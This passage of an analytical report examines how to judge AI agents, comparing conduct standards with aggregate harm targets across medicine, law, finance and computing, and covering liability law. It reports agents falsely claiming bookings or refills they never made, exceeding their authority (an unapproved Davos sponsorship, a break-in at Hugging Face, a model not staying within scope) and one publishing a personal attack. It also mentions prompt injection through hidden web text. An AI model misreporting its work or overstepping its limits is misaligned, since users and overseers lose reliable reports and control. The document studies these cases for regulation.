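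Anthropic also tells Claude to allow for the ways it differs from a human professional. Claude often can't check who it is talking to, and copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. For risky requests, Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the reply that would have the best overall result, which is closer to an aggregate target. If 1,000 people ask which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, nearly all of them want to stay safe, so answering probably does more good than refusing, even if one of them means harm.

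The part of OpenAI's Model Spec closest to a professional standard is its rules for agents. Under these rules, an agent should keep to the scope of work it has agreed with the user, avoid side effects the user would not want, and report those it can't avoid.

These rules apply case by case, and neither company's document sets a permitted failure rate. The companies report failure rates in the system cards they publish with new models. For example, they might give the share of simulated attacks in which hidden text on a web page took control of an agent. If a model exceeds its authority in one test out of 1,000, it has broken the company's rule once, and the company would report a failure rate of 0.1%. Testers deliberately choose difficult cases, so that rate is a poor guide to how often the model fails in ordinary use, and an even worse guide to how many people it harms.

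### Grading a health agent's conversations

Medicine has the most detailed tests of conduct. In *PatientAgentBench*, Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues at Amazon (2026) tested ten AI models as assistants to patients at a simulated primary-care clinic. Each model had 15 tools for tasks such as booking appointments, requesting prescription refills and messaging a doctor. Another AI model played the patient, who might be anxious, terse or sceptical, for example. The assistant could read the patient's medical record but had to ask why the patient had come.

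All ten models were tested on the same 1,200 scenarios. About two-thirds involved several illnesses or medicines, a harder mix than most clinics see.

Two AI judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, graded every conversation from 1 to 5 on six dimensions, including clinical safety, the accuracy of bookings and other tasks, and triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care and from whom). They applied 102 general criteria that the researchers had developed with clinicians, rather than an answer key. They could also check the tool records to see whether an agent had made a booking it claimed to have made. Certain errors, such as failing to give crisis resources to a patient in a mental-health emergency, required the lowest score. A conversation passed on a dimension if the two judges' average score was at least 3 ("adequate").

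This is a conduct standard applied on a large scale. The judges also knew the patient's full story, which the agent did not. Judging the agent with that knowledge seems fair when it could have learned the missing facts by asking, since a careful nurse would have asked.

| Model | Passed on clinical safety | Passed on task accuracy | Passed on triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 98% | 76% |
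| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98% | 98% | 88% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 98% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98% | 97% | 86% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, the weakest | 56% | 58% | 32% |

The four best agents passed 97–99% of conversations on safety and task accuracy but did clearly worse on triage. Vatanparvar and colleagues write that the weakest agent failed on clinical safety in about one case in six. They seem to count only the lowest scores, because 44% of that agent's conversations fell below the pass mark.

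The researchers also combined the six grades into a weighted average, in which clinical safety has a weight of 2.0 out of 8.3. An agent that scored 1 for safety and 5 for everything else would get

(2.0 × 1 + 6.3 × 5) ÷ 8.3 = 4.04

That is a good overall score for a conversation with a critical safety failure. The researchers recognise this and advise developers to check each dimension separately and not to treat the average as a safety test. But the pass mark has a milder version of the same problem. If one judge finds a critical error and gives a 1, and the other gives a 5, the average is 3 and the conversation passes. One favourable opinion can therefore clear the agent, much as it can clear a doctor under *Bolam*.

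### Which failures remain?

When the best agents failed outright on clinical safety, it was almost always because they left out a crisis hotline. They also sometimes passed on details without checking them. Some agents built on Claude models repeatedly told a patient that an appointment was on 2 July when the booking was for 3 July. The weakest agents claimed to have booked appointments or ordered refills when they had done neither. This is much worse, because a patient who believes a refill is on its way may run out of medicine.

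The triage failures were less obvious. Nearly all the agents recognised a clear emergency and told the patient to get urgent help. They did worse when a patient with serious problems asked for something routine. In the researchers' example, a patient whose record shows several medicines, suicidal thoughts and worsening symptoms asks to change pharmacy. Agents often made the change without first asking the few questions a careful clinician would have asked. Koopman similarly argued about the Santa Monica collision that reacting well to a visible danger is only part of being careful.

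Developers can use a test like this to find what to fix. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 extra instructions on clinical screening and safety, without changing the model, its average triage score rose from 3.70 to 4.36.

The same test can also show differences between groups of patients. Nine of the ten agents got their lowest helpfulness scores with transgender patients, although the largest gap was only 0.19 points on the five-point scale. The researchers want clinicians to examine whether the difference reflects bias or a sound medical reason.

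### How far can anyone trust the pass rates?

Eight clinicians graded a sample of 75 conversations to check the AI judges. On clinical safety, the judges came within one point of the clinicians' average 79% of the time. That is a loose standard, because a single point can separate a pass from a fail. The judges scored safety 0.95 points lower than the clinicians on average, so the clinicians would probably have passed more conversations. The clinicians also disagreed with each other, most of all on helpfulness, where they came within one point of each other only 63% of the time.

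One scoring rule raises the pass rates. The judges awarded a 4 by default when a conversation gave the agent little chance to show its skill on a dimension, so some passes come from conversations that barely tested that skill.

The biggest gap is that no human took the test. Nobody knows how often a receptionist who changes a patient's pharmacy, or a nurse who answers questions about symptoms, would pass. A 98% pass rate could be better or worse than that of the staff the agent would replace. The researchers do not claim to know which, and they say that a pass does not show that an agent is safe to deploy.

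### Harmful advice, and a comparison with doctors

Earlier studies of medical chatbots had the same gap. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) compared four chatbots with one another but not with doctors. Physicians reviewed 888 of the chatbots' answers to questions that patients might ask. The share they judged unsafe ranged from 5% to 13%, depending on the chatbot. The chatbots included GPT-4o and Llama 3, which newer models have since overtaken.

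Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, came closer to comparing AI with humans. They started with real cases in which a family doctor or other generalist had written to a specialist for advice, and changed details to protect the patients. For each of 100 cases, they listed dozens of actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, then rated every option from 1 to 9.

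| Rating | Meaning | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 9 | The doctor should do this | Leaving it out |
| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | Nothing |
| 1 to 3 | The doctor should not do this | Recommending it |

For a simple urinary infection, the physicians might rate a urine test high and opioid painkillers low. The middle band allows for professional disagreement, as the set C(x) does in the conduct standard. Ratings at either end of the scale mark severe errors, but an error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it that way.

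Across 20 general AI models and four specialised medical tools, the share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The specialised tools, which look up medical literature before answering, made the fewest errors.

Wu and colleagues also scored doing nothing, which had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. Every AI system they tested did better. They argue that anyone worried about AI advice should ask "compared with what?", since many patients wait a long time for a specialist. That is a fair question, and supporters of an aggregate target ask it about robotaxis too. But doing nothing is a very weak baseline, because a patient who can't see a specialist still has the doctor who wrote the letter.

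These figures also describe potential harm, since nobody treated a patient on the AI's advice. An omission hurts someone only if the doctor reading the advice doesn't notice it. The grading program often marked a step as missing when the advice implied it but didn't state it.

To see how doctors would do, the researchers recruited 101 American generalists, who each wrote plans for six cases. They worked without AI on two, had access to GPT-5.4 on two, and could use any resource on the other two. The researchers compared doctors and AI by a score called F1, which combines two measures:

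F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of someone's recommendations that the experts approved, and recall is the share of the experts' recommended actions that the person included. Both measures give more weight to more serious errors.

Doctors with access to AI scored higher than doctors without it, but lower than many AI systems working alone. They often left out the AI's good suggestions. If they had added all of its suggestions to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did and higher than the AI. This may be the best arrangement, though few of them used it.

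This is good evidence that AI can write more complete plans than a generalist, but F1 does not measure harm. Suppose a doctor has a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.65, while an AI system has 0.85 for both. The AI's F1 is higher, at 0.85 to the doctor's 0.77, although 15% of its recommendations are wrong, compared with 5% of the doctor's. Whether patients would be safer with the AI depends on how much harm the wrong recommendations and the omissions would cause. A busy doctor may also leave out routine follow-up that any colleague would take for granted, although the instructions asked for a full plan.

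### Utah's automated prescription renewals

In January 2026 Utah let a company called Doctronic use an AI agent to renew prescriptions without a doctor approving each one, under a state programme that relaxes some rules for trials of AI. Politico reported at the time that the pilot covered about 190 common medicines and excluded painkillers and drugs for attention deficit disorder. Doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. After that the agent would handle renewals alone and send uncertain cases to a doctor.

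Those terms are based on conduct, because the doctors check whether each renewal was right. The company's main evidence was also about single decisions. It told the state that its treatment plans had matched those of doctors in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, or all but four. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show who was right in those four cases or how serious the differences were. Urgent care is also a different job from renewing a prescription for someone who already takes the medicine.

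Even if doctors found no mistakes in 250 renewals, the true error rate for that class of medicine could be as high as 1.2%, or 120 errors in 10,000 renewals, though most of those errors might be harmless.

Prescription renewal would suit an aggregate target better than most medical work. Every renewal is recorded, so renewals are easy to count, and many doctors renew the same drugs for similar patients. Utah planned to track safety outcomes, cost and how promptly patients got their medicine. To test for a positive risk balance, the state would also need to know how often patients were harmed after a doctor renewed the same drugs, and after nobody renewed them in time.

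### Law, finance and office work

When AI makes mistakes in legal work, courts judge the lawyer who used it. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and kept defending the brief after others questioned whether the decisions existed. The judge found that the lawyers had abandoned their duty to check what they filed.

That approach works when a person reviews the output before anything happens, but it is harder to apply when an agent acts alone. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) examines how regulators in Britain and the European Union would handle such agents. Microsoft partly funded the research.

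They find that regulators mostly judge outcomes or company procedures rather than the agent's decision. British financial rules and European data protection law require firms to achieve certain outcomes, and in theory it doesn't matter why a firm failed. When the Dutch tax authority's automated system wrongly marked thousands of people as suspected fraudsters, the tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the data protection authority rejected that defence. In practice, though, regulators are often lenient towards firms that followed official guidance. The EU's AI Act relies more on procedure, such as whether a company tested its system, kept records and trained the staff who oversee it. A company could do all of that and still run an agent that makes bad decisions.

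Some rules instead require reasonable care, so a regulator applying them needs a standard for the decision itself. Reed and colleagues propose that an AI system should perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation. For tasks with agreed measurements, such as reading medical scans, regulators could set a minimum score at the human level and raise it over time. For most other work, people in the same occupation would judge the agent, as doctors judge other doctors.

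The proposal therefore uses both tests, depending on the data. Comparing scores on thousands of scans is an aggregate test, while asking an accountant whether a colleague might have made a particular entry is a test of conduct. The proposal also doesn't specify which human to compare the agent with. Suppose clerks at an insurer wrongly reject three claims in 100 and an agent wrongly rejects two, one of them because it invented a clause in the policy. The agent makes fewer errors than the average clerk, but experienced clerks reviewing the rejection based on the invented clause would say that no competent colleague could have made it.

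Reed and colleagues say that their standard has practical advantages because people already accept human performance and firms already live with the risk that an employee will go rogue. In a footnote, they allow for a lower standard where skilled people are scarce. For example, society might accept a diagnostic system slightly worse than the average specialist if patients got a diagnosis much sooner.

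The comparison with an employee fails when many firms use similar agents. The paper warns that agents built on similar models and data may choose the same strategy without any agreement between their owners. If agents at a hundred investment firms all sell the same shares on the same morning, their combined sales could crash the market, even though an expert who reviewed each sale separately would find nothing wrong. Reed and colleagues therefore want regulators to watch the whole system in real time, probably with AI systems of their own.

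They also point out that a firm has a reason not to measure its agent's failures, because close monitoring creates evidence that a regulator can use against it. A firm that barely monitors its agent can claim it didn't know about the failures. Robotaxi companies are less able to do this because federal rules require them to report crashes.

### Judging the design of an agent

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes a "Reasonable Agent Standard" that avoids judging the agent's decisions at all. It applies to the design of the system, which would need four features:

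- The agent must describe any high-risk action, such as a large payment, and get the user's approval first.
- When it gives advice, it must show its sources and how uncertain it is.
- During long tasks, it must check that it is still doing what the user wanted.
- Its developer or operator must keep records that nobody can secretly alter.

In one of Yao's cases, a man named Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he couldn't pay the sponsorship, and ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Under Yao's standard, the central question is whether the system had a step requiring the agent to ask before committing him to a large payment.

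The agent would also fail a conduct standard, since a careful human assistant would have woken Heyneman or waited. But judging an agent's design can give a different result from judging its conduct. If the agent had asked and a sleepy Heyneman had tapped "approve", the design might pass even though no competent assistant would have recommended the deal. An agent that had no approval step but never overspent would fail on design and pass on conduct.

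Yao argues that courts can inspect an AI's design more easily than they can judge whether its output was reasonable, because judging the output takes expertise in machine learning that most judges and juries lack. Some outputs do require that expertise, but the judge in *Mata* didn't need it to see that the cases did not exist. A stronger reason to inspect the design is that a regulator can do it before anyone gets hurt. Yao acknowledges that the framework is untested and that people may get used to approval requests and stop reading them. The companies most likely to face a claim would also control the records, so Yao would let courts hold missing records against them.

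*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) also considers how developers built the system. It proposes treating the system's safety features as indirect evidence of how much care its developers and users took. The law would still hold those people responsible, not the AI.

### Computing and the limits of authority

People in computing usually judge an agent's conduct by whether it stayed within its authority. Programs such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can ask for permission before they run certain commands or connect to the internet. Yao notes that these checks cover technical risks and may not stop an agent from harming someone in another way. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that an agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. The agent's operator had reportedly allowed it to write blog posts and had not read this one before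 it appeared.

A more serious case came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. About 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack, according to an investigation by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI. Reed and colleagues cite a news report of the episode as an example of behaviour that might be criminal if a human did it.

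The same issue came up two months later with a planned product. Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. The public had never used it, so there was no record of harm in ordinary use. OpenAI judged the model by its behaviour in tests and did not need to show that it would cause more damage than human programmers do.

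The word "reliably" suggests that OpenAI was still considering how often the model overstepped, not only whether it ever did. The acceptable rate depends on what the agent can access. A rate of one unauthorized action in 10,000 tasks may be tolerable for an agent that tidies one person's files but far too high for one that can change a hospital's network.

### What these fields lack

Regulators can apply an aggregate target to Waymo because they have the number of crashes, the number of miles driven and a crash rate for human drivers in the same cities. For AI agents outside driving, at least one of the equivalent figures is usually missing.

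| Field | What people judge | Harm in real use | Exposure | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis | Crashes, and single incidents | Companies must report crashes | Waymo publishes its miles | Known from police and mileage data |
| Health assistants | Graded conversations | Not part of the test | Test conversations only | Unknown |
| Medical advice | Actions a system recommends or omits | Potential harm only | Test cases only | Doctors' F1 scores, not a harm rate |
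| Finance and office work | Customers' outcomes and firms' precautions | Known mainly from complaints and investigations | Rarely public | Known for a few measurable tasks |
| Computing | Actions outside the agent's authority | Known from single incidents | Rarely public | Unknown |

Harm is easier to see in driving than in other work done by AI agents. A crash happens at a definite time and place, and the police often record it. If a health assistant fails to ask about a symptom, the patient may fall ill weeks later, and nobody may connect the illness to the conversation. A wrong figure in a company's accounts may never be noticed.

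Exposure is also easier to compare on the road. A mile is the same unit of exposure for a robotaxi and a human driver, but an office agent may do in one task what a clerk would do in five. Counting finished jobs, such as claims settled or prescriptions renewed, avoids most of this problem.

The easiest gap to fill may be how often humans breach the conduct standard. Researchers could put nurses and receptionists through the same simulated conversations as the health agents and have the same judges grade both without knowing which were human. This would show whether the agents or the staff breached the standard more often, but not which harmed more patients. Neither comparison is possible for tasks that no human has ever done.

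## Which standard should a given AI agent meet?

Choosing a standard for an agent can start with six questions about its work. Three concern whether an aggregate target can be measured: can people count the harms, is there a fair human rate to compare them with, and are there many similar cases? The other three concern whether meeting that target would be enough: can the harm be undone, does the risk fall on people who don't benefit, and does anyone have a right to reasons for the decision?

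### Can anyone measure the total?

An aggregate target is better suited to AI agents whose harm can be counted. A hospital, for example, can find out that a patient with a brain bleed waited nine hours for someone to read the scan. Harm from legal work is harder to count, because hardly anyone knows how much money companies lose through contract clauses their lawyers overlooked. Reviewers can still read the lawyers' work, so a conduct standard makes more sense when harm is hidden in this way.

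A hospital or regulator should count an agent's failures, since the company behind it has reason not to look for them. Ramakrishnan warns in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that the threat of lawsuits discourages AI developers from even investigating new risks.

The case for an aggregate target is also stronger when the agent's rate of harm can be compared fairly with a human rate, which requires humans who did the same work on similar cases. If an agent renews prescriptions for healthy patients and passes the difficult ones to doctors, its rate of harm may be low only because its cases were easier. Koopman and Widen suggest that requiring a very large safety margin, tenfold or more, could let analysts ignore minor differences of this kind, though the agent would then have to be much safer than necessary. If no human has done the work, a regulator can set an absolute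 limit on harm or judge the agent's conduct.

Statistics on total harm are most informative when an agent handles many similar cases. The results of fifty thousand routine renewals help predict the next one, but fifty company mergers are too few and too varied to predict much about another. When cases are few or varied, a conduct standard is the better choice because reviewers can apply it to a single decision.

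### Would a good total be enough?

If people can easily undo an agent's mistakes, requiring low average harm may be enough. Permanent harm favours a conduct standard, because one action can outweigh everything the agent has saved. Suppose an agent saves one hour of work per task, but once in 100,000 tasks it erases data that takes 200,000 hours to rebuild. The erasures lose an average of two hours per task, twice what the agent saves, yet a trial of 10,000 tasks has a 90% chance of missing the problem. A rule against erasing data without approval would address this risk from the start.

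An aggregate target is easier to defend when the people at risk also benefit. A patient who gets a quicker prescription renewal bears the risk of a wrong one, so the patient has reason to accept a lower average risk. But people whose personal data sits on a company's server gain little when the company hires a cheaper administrator. To protect them, a regulator can add a subgroup floor if it can count the harm they suffer, or a conduct standard if it can't.

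A right to reasons also favours a conduct standard. If an agent refuses to renew a patient's prescription, telling the patient that the agent is right more often than doctors doesn't explain the refusal. The agent's own explanation may not help much either. Reed and colleagues point out that a language model, asked why it did something, produces a plausible account that has no necessary connection with the truth. Reviewers should check the decision against the record instead. A refusal because of poor kidney function is defensible if the test result is in the patient's file and the drug is dangerous at that level of kidney function.

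One answer can override the others. For example, if nobody can count the harms, an aggregate target can't be the main test, however well it suits the work in other ways.

### Four agents

The table gives answers for a typical version of each agent. They are judgements, and a particular hospital or company might answer differently.

| | Sorts scans by urgency | Renews prescriptions | Reviews contracts | Administers computer systems |
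|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can people count the harms? | Yes | Mostly | Rarely | Outages yes, leaks often not |
| Is there a fair human rate? | Yes, from past queues | Obtainable | Hardly ever | Rarely |
| Are cases numerous and alike? | Yes | Yes | Only standard contracts | Only routine tasks |
| Can anyone undo the harm? | Not after a long delay | Often | Usually, before signing | Often not |
| Does the risk fall on people who don't benefit? | Mostly not | Mostly not, but frail patients bear more | Mostly not | Yes |
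| Does somebody have a right to reasons? | Seldom | Yes, after a refusal | Yes | Yes, after an incident |
| **Verdict** | Aggregate target with floors | Both tests | Conduct standard | Conduct standard with limits on authority |

An aggregate target suits an agent that decides only which scans a radiologist reads first. The radiologist eventually reads them all, so the hospital learns which were urgent and how long each one waited. Suppose 50 patients in 1,000 need urgent treatment, and each would wait 10 hours if the hospital read scans in order of arrival. The agent moves 45 of them to the front, where they wait one hour, and misses five, who wait 11 hours. The average wait for urgent patients falls from 10 hours to two. The target should come with minimum standards for groups such as children and a maximum wait for every scan.

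The five patients can object that the agent made them wait longer, perhaps with a bleed that any radiologist would have spotted. They have a strong case for compensation. But if the hospital kept the old queue until an agent could match a radiologist on every scan, the other 45 would each wait nine hours longer.

**Prescriptions.** Renewals suit an aggregate target, and health records can link them to later hospital admissions. The agent should also meet a standard for each decision, because a wrong renewal can kill and some patients are much frailer than others. The main argument against requiring both is that patients may run out of medicine while a useful agent waits for approval. The specification below quantifies that harm.

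A bad contract clause may do no damage for years, and lawyers disagree about which clauses are bad, so experienced lawyers should review a sample of the agent's work. English law already applies a conduct standard to professionals who use AI. According to CMS's *UKJT consultation*, a law firm's summary of a draft statement on AI and English law, they must use reasonable skill and care in choosing, supervising and checking it, and telling the client about the AI does not excuse poor oversight.

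A client might reply that professional standards protect an expensive service. Suppose 1,000 contracts contain 50 dangerous clauses, spread evenly. The client can afford to have a lawyer read only 100 of the contracts, and the lawyer finds all five dangerous clauses in them. The agent reads all 1,000 and finds 40, but some of the ten it misses are obvious. The client is much better off with the agent. A careful lawyer could defend using it for that search, after warning the client about the misses and personally reading the most important contracts. This defense depends on the lawyer's choice of tool being reasonable, so it works only while a lawyer is responsible for the result.

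**Computer systems.** An administrator's worst mistakes are rare and permanent, and they often hurt outsiders, so the agent needs firm limits on what it may do. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that published incidents have made unauthorised, irreversible actions foreseeable to any company that deploys an agent, even if nobody could predict the particular one. They think a responsible director couldn't approve an agent without limits on its authority and a way to revoke that authority. They report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after several alleged cyberattacks, including the one on Hugging Face. California alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

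With such limits, an agent may act too late, because an attacker can copy a database in the minutes it takes to wake someone for permission. The limits should therefore depend on whether an administrator can reverse the action. The agent could disconnect an office server at once but would need approval to wipe it, or to disconnect a server that runs a hospital's monitors.

### A specification for the prescription agent

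Koopman and Widen would require an automated vehicle to meet several criteria at once, and the specification below likewise sets several for the prescription agent. **All its numbers are illustrative.** They are based on the assumption that doctors breach the conduct standard in one renewal in 250 and cause serious harm in one in 5,000. A regulator would have to measure both rates first. Serious harm means a death or emergency admission that reviewers trace to the renewal decision, including a wrongful refusal.

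| Part | Requirement | Evidence | If the agent fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden acts | Never renew a drug outside the approved list, raise a dose, renew a drug that a doctor has stopped or that the record lists as a serious allergy, or report a renewal it has not made | A separate program checks every decision | The company suspends the agent for that class of drug the same day, contacts the patients and proves a fix |
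| Breach rate | Below 1 in 500, with 95% confidence | Pharmacists review 5,000 random decisions and find no more than 4 breaches | Doctors approve every renewal until the agent passes on 5,000 new decisions |
| Serious harm | At least 25% less than doctors cause, with 95% confidence | No more than 40 serious harms in 350,000 renewals, where doctors would cause about 70 | From 41 to 70, the agent stays on a provisional licence and starts a new count; above 70, it loses the licence |
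| Group floors | A breach rate no higher than doctors' for patients who are over 75, are pregnant, have kidney disease, take ten or more medicines, or need an interpreter | Pharmacists review 1,600 decisions for each group and find no more than 2 breaches | Doctors take over that group's renewals, and the agent keeps the rest |

Here 95% confidence means that an agent exactly at the limit would pass at most one time in 20. The pharmacists would not see what happened to the patients, so that hindsight bias doesn't affect their judgments.

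The agent would start with a doctor approving every renewal, as in the first stage of Utah's pilot. Pharmacists can measure breaches at this stage by grading the agent's uncorrected proposals. They can't measure the harm the agent would cause working alone, because doctors would catch many of its mistakes. The regulator can therefore test for serious harm only after giving the agent a provisional licence.

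An early check would limit the damage from a bad agent. Doctors would cause about 10 serious harms in 50,000 renewals, so the regulator could suspend the agent if it had caused 18 or more by that point. An agent as safe as doctors would reach 18 by chance about 1% of the time, while one twice as dangerous would reach it about 70% of the time.

The floors are based on breaches rather than serious harms because doctors would cause only three or four serious harms in a group that receives 5% of the 350,000 renewals. A new version of the agent would have to pass the breach review and meet the floors again before release.

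### What the combination costs

Pharmacists would review 13,000 decisions, which would take about 1,080 hours at five minutes each. An agent that handled 1,000 renewals a day would need almost a year to reach 350,000 renewals. That total is enough only if the doctors' rate is already known from health records. Assigning patients to the agent or a doctor at random would make the comparison fairer, but the trial would have to estimate both rates, which would take about 560,000 renewals by the agent and as many by doctors.

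Some good agents would fail. For example, an agent might breach the standard once in 2,000 renewals and cause half as much serious harm as doctors, with the same results in every group. It would have an 89% chance of passing the general breach review, a 78% chance of passing all five floors and an 82% chance of passing the harm test. If those chances are independent, it would pass all three only 58% of the time. An agent that prevented a third of serious harms would pass the harm test only 18% of the time.

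If the better agent could take over 10 million renewals a year, each year of delay would also lead to about 1,000 more serious harms.

The 25% margin is the easiest part to give up. If the agent only had to be safer than doctors, 100,000 renewals would be enough to give the better agent about the same chance of passing. The list of forbidden acts is worth keeping because violations are easy to check for and no careful doctor would defend them. Dropping the floors would mean 8,000 fewer reviews, but the regulator might then miss a fault that affects only pregnant patients.

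### Permission and payment are separate decisions

Suppose the licensed agent renews a million prescriptions a year and causes 100 serious harms, where doctors would have caused 200. It can stay in use while the patients it harmed claim compensation. The regulator might also suspend an agent for a forbidden act that hurt nobody, in which case no one would be owed compensation.

The rule determines which patients get paid. Suppose the company's carelessness caused 10 of the 100 harms, defects that it could not reasonably have prevented caused 20, and the other 70 were drug reactions that nobody could have foreseen. If each payment is $50,000 and we ignore legal costs, the rules compare as follows.

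| Rule | What the patient must show | Patients paid | Cost per renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Somebody's carelessness caused the injury | 10 | $0.50 |
| Strict product liability | A defect in the product caused the injury | 30 | $1.50 |
| No-fault fund | The renewal caused the injury | 100 | $5.00 |

Negligence would cover more patients if courts judged the agent's own conduct, as Widen and Koopman propose for cars. Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main rule for general-purpose AI models, partly because it takes more account of benefits to people other than the developer and its customers. To make negligence easier for victims to use, he would let a case go to a jury without further proof of carelessness if a model clearly violated legitimate expectations of safe performance. This would seem to cover an agent that reported a renewal it had never made.

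*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that American product liability, though nominally strict, has moved back towards negligence for faulty designs and warnings. It presents genuinely strict liability as a workable option for AI.

For the largest harms, even strict liability may leave victims unpaid. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from a campaign group, would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable for catastrophes. The group warns that one failure could cause losses that no insurer could absorb. A regulator therefore has to prevent such harm by requiring permission in advance.

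A no-fault fund pays the most people and requires the least from them. But if every company pays the same levy, a careless one has little reason to improve. One solution is to pay the patient first and then seek repayment from the manufacturer. Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that state health bodies in Denmark, Iceland and France do this. For the prescription agent, combining a fund like this with strict liability for defects seems best, because patients would get their money quickly and the company would still pay for its product's faults.

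Hospitals, too, may have to pay even when they haven't been careless. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that, according to the draft statement on English law, a health service trust could be liable for harm from a fault in another company's diagnostic tool, even if the trust had taken all reasonable steps. The trust could then seek a contribution from the developer. One of the five patients whom the scan agent missed might therefore have a claim while the hospital kept using the agent.

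### The EU's Product Liability Directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) treats software as a product and holds manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The old directive still governs earlier products, so both will be in force for about ten years.

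Each member state must also write the directive into its own law, and progress has been uneven. Legal 500 describes Germany as well advanced and Spain as still at an early stage in October. Ireland had not published a draft law by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, so a company could cite its agent's low total harm. But several rules focus on the particular failure. A court must presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use, or if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury. If a government wrote the specification's forbidden acts into law, a patient harmed by one of them would start with that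 presumption, which the company could try to rebut.

A licence alone would probably not protect the company. The company can escape liability if complying with the law caused the defect, but not merely because it passed the required tests. It can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, a defence that may matter a lot for AI. But it can't escape liability by arguing that the defect arose after the sale if the cause was a software update under its control.

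The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. A patient harmed by the scan or prescription agent could claim under it, but a business whose servers the system administration agent wiped could not, nor could a client who lost money through a badly reviewed contract. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes.

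The EU planned a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that EU lawmakers are now divided over whether to revive such rules. Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework* describes a decree that Italy has adopted on its own, in force since 30 September 2026, which lets people harmed by AI obtain evidence, benefit from a presumption of causation and sue the insurer directly. In Britain, the Law Commission has proposed treating software and AI as products under strict liability. Its consultation closes on 14 January 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

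### The American Law Institute's project

The United States has no equivalent statute. In October 2024, the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics whose work American courts often follow, approved a project on AI liability, *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. Its reporters, the scholars who draft the text, are Ramakrishnan and Geistfeld, the professor who would judge a car's design by its fleet's results.

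The project is unfinished. The American Law Institute scheduled a meeting of advisers and members for 26 June 2026 to discuss a draft, but it shares drafts only with members and participants. According to Ballard Spahr's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* (2026), Geistfeld explained that there are too few AI cases to summarise, so the project examines what existing law would require if properly adapted to the technology.

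The public therefore can't yet tell whether the Institute will favour negligence or strict liability. Ramakrishnan's article leans towards negligence. An article summarised on the American Law Institute's website, *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that scholars who favour strict liability overlook how much it would raise the cost of compensating people through insurance.

The project covers only bodily injury and property damage. It could help a patient harmed by the prescription agent, but a client who lost money over a contract would still have to bring another kind of claim, such as a negligence claim against the law firm.
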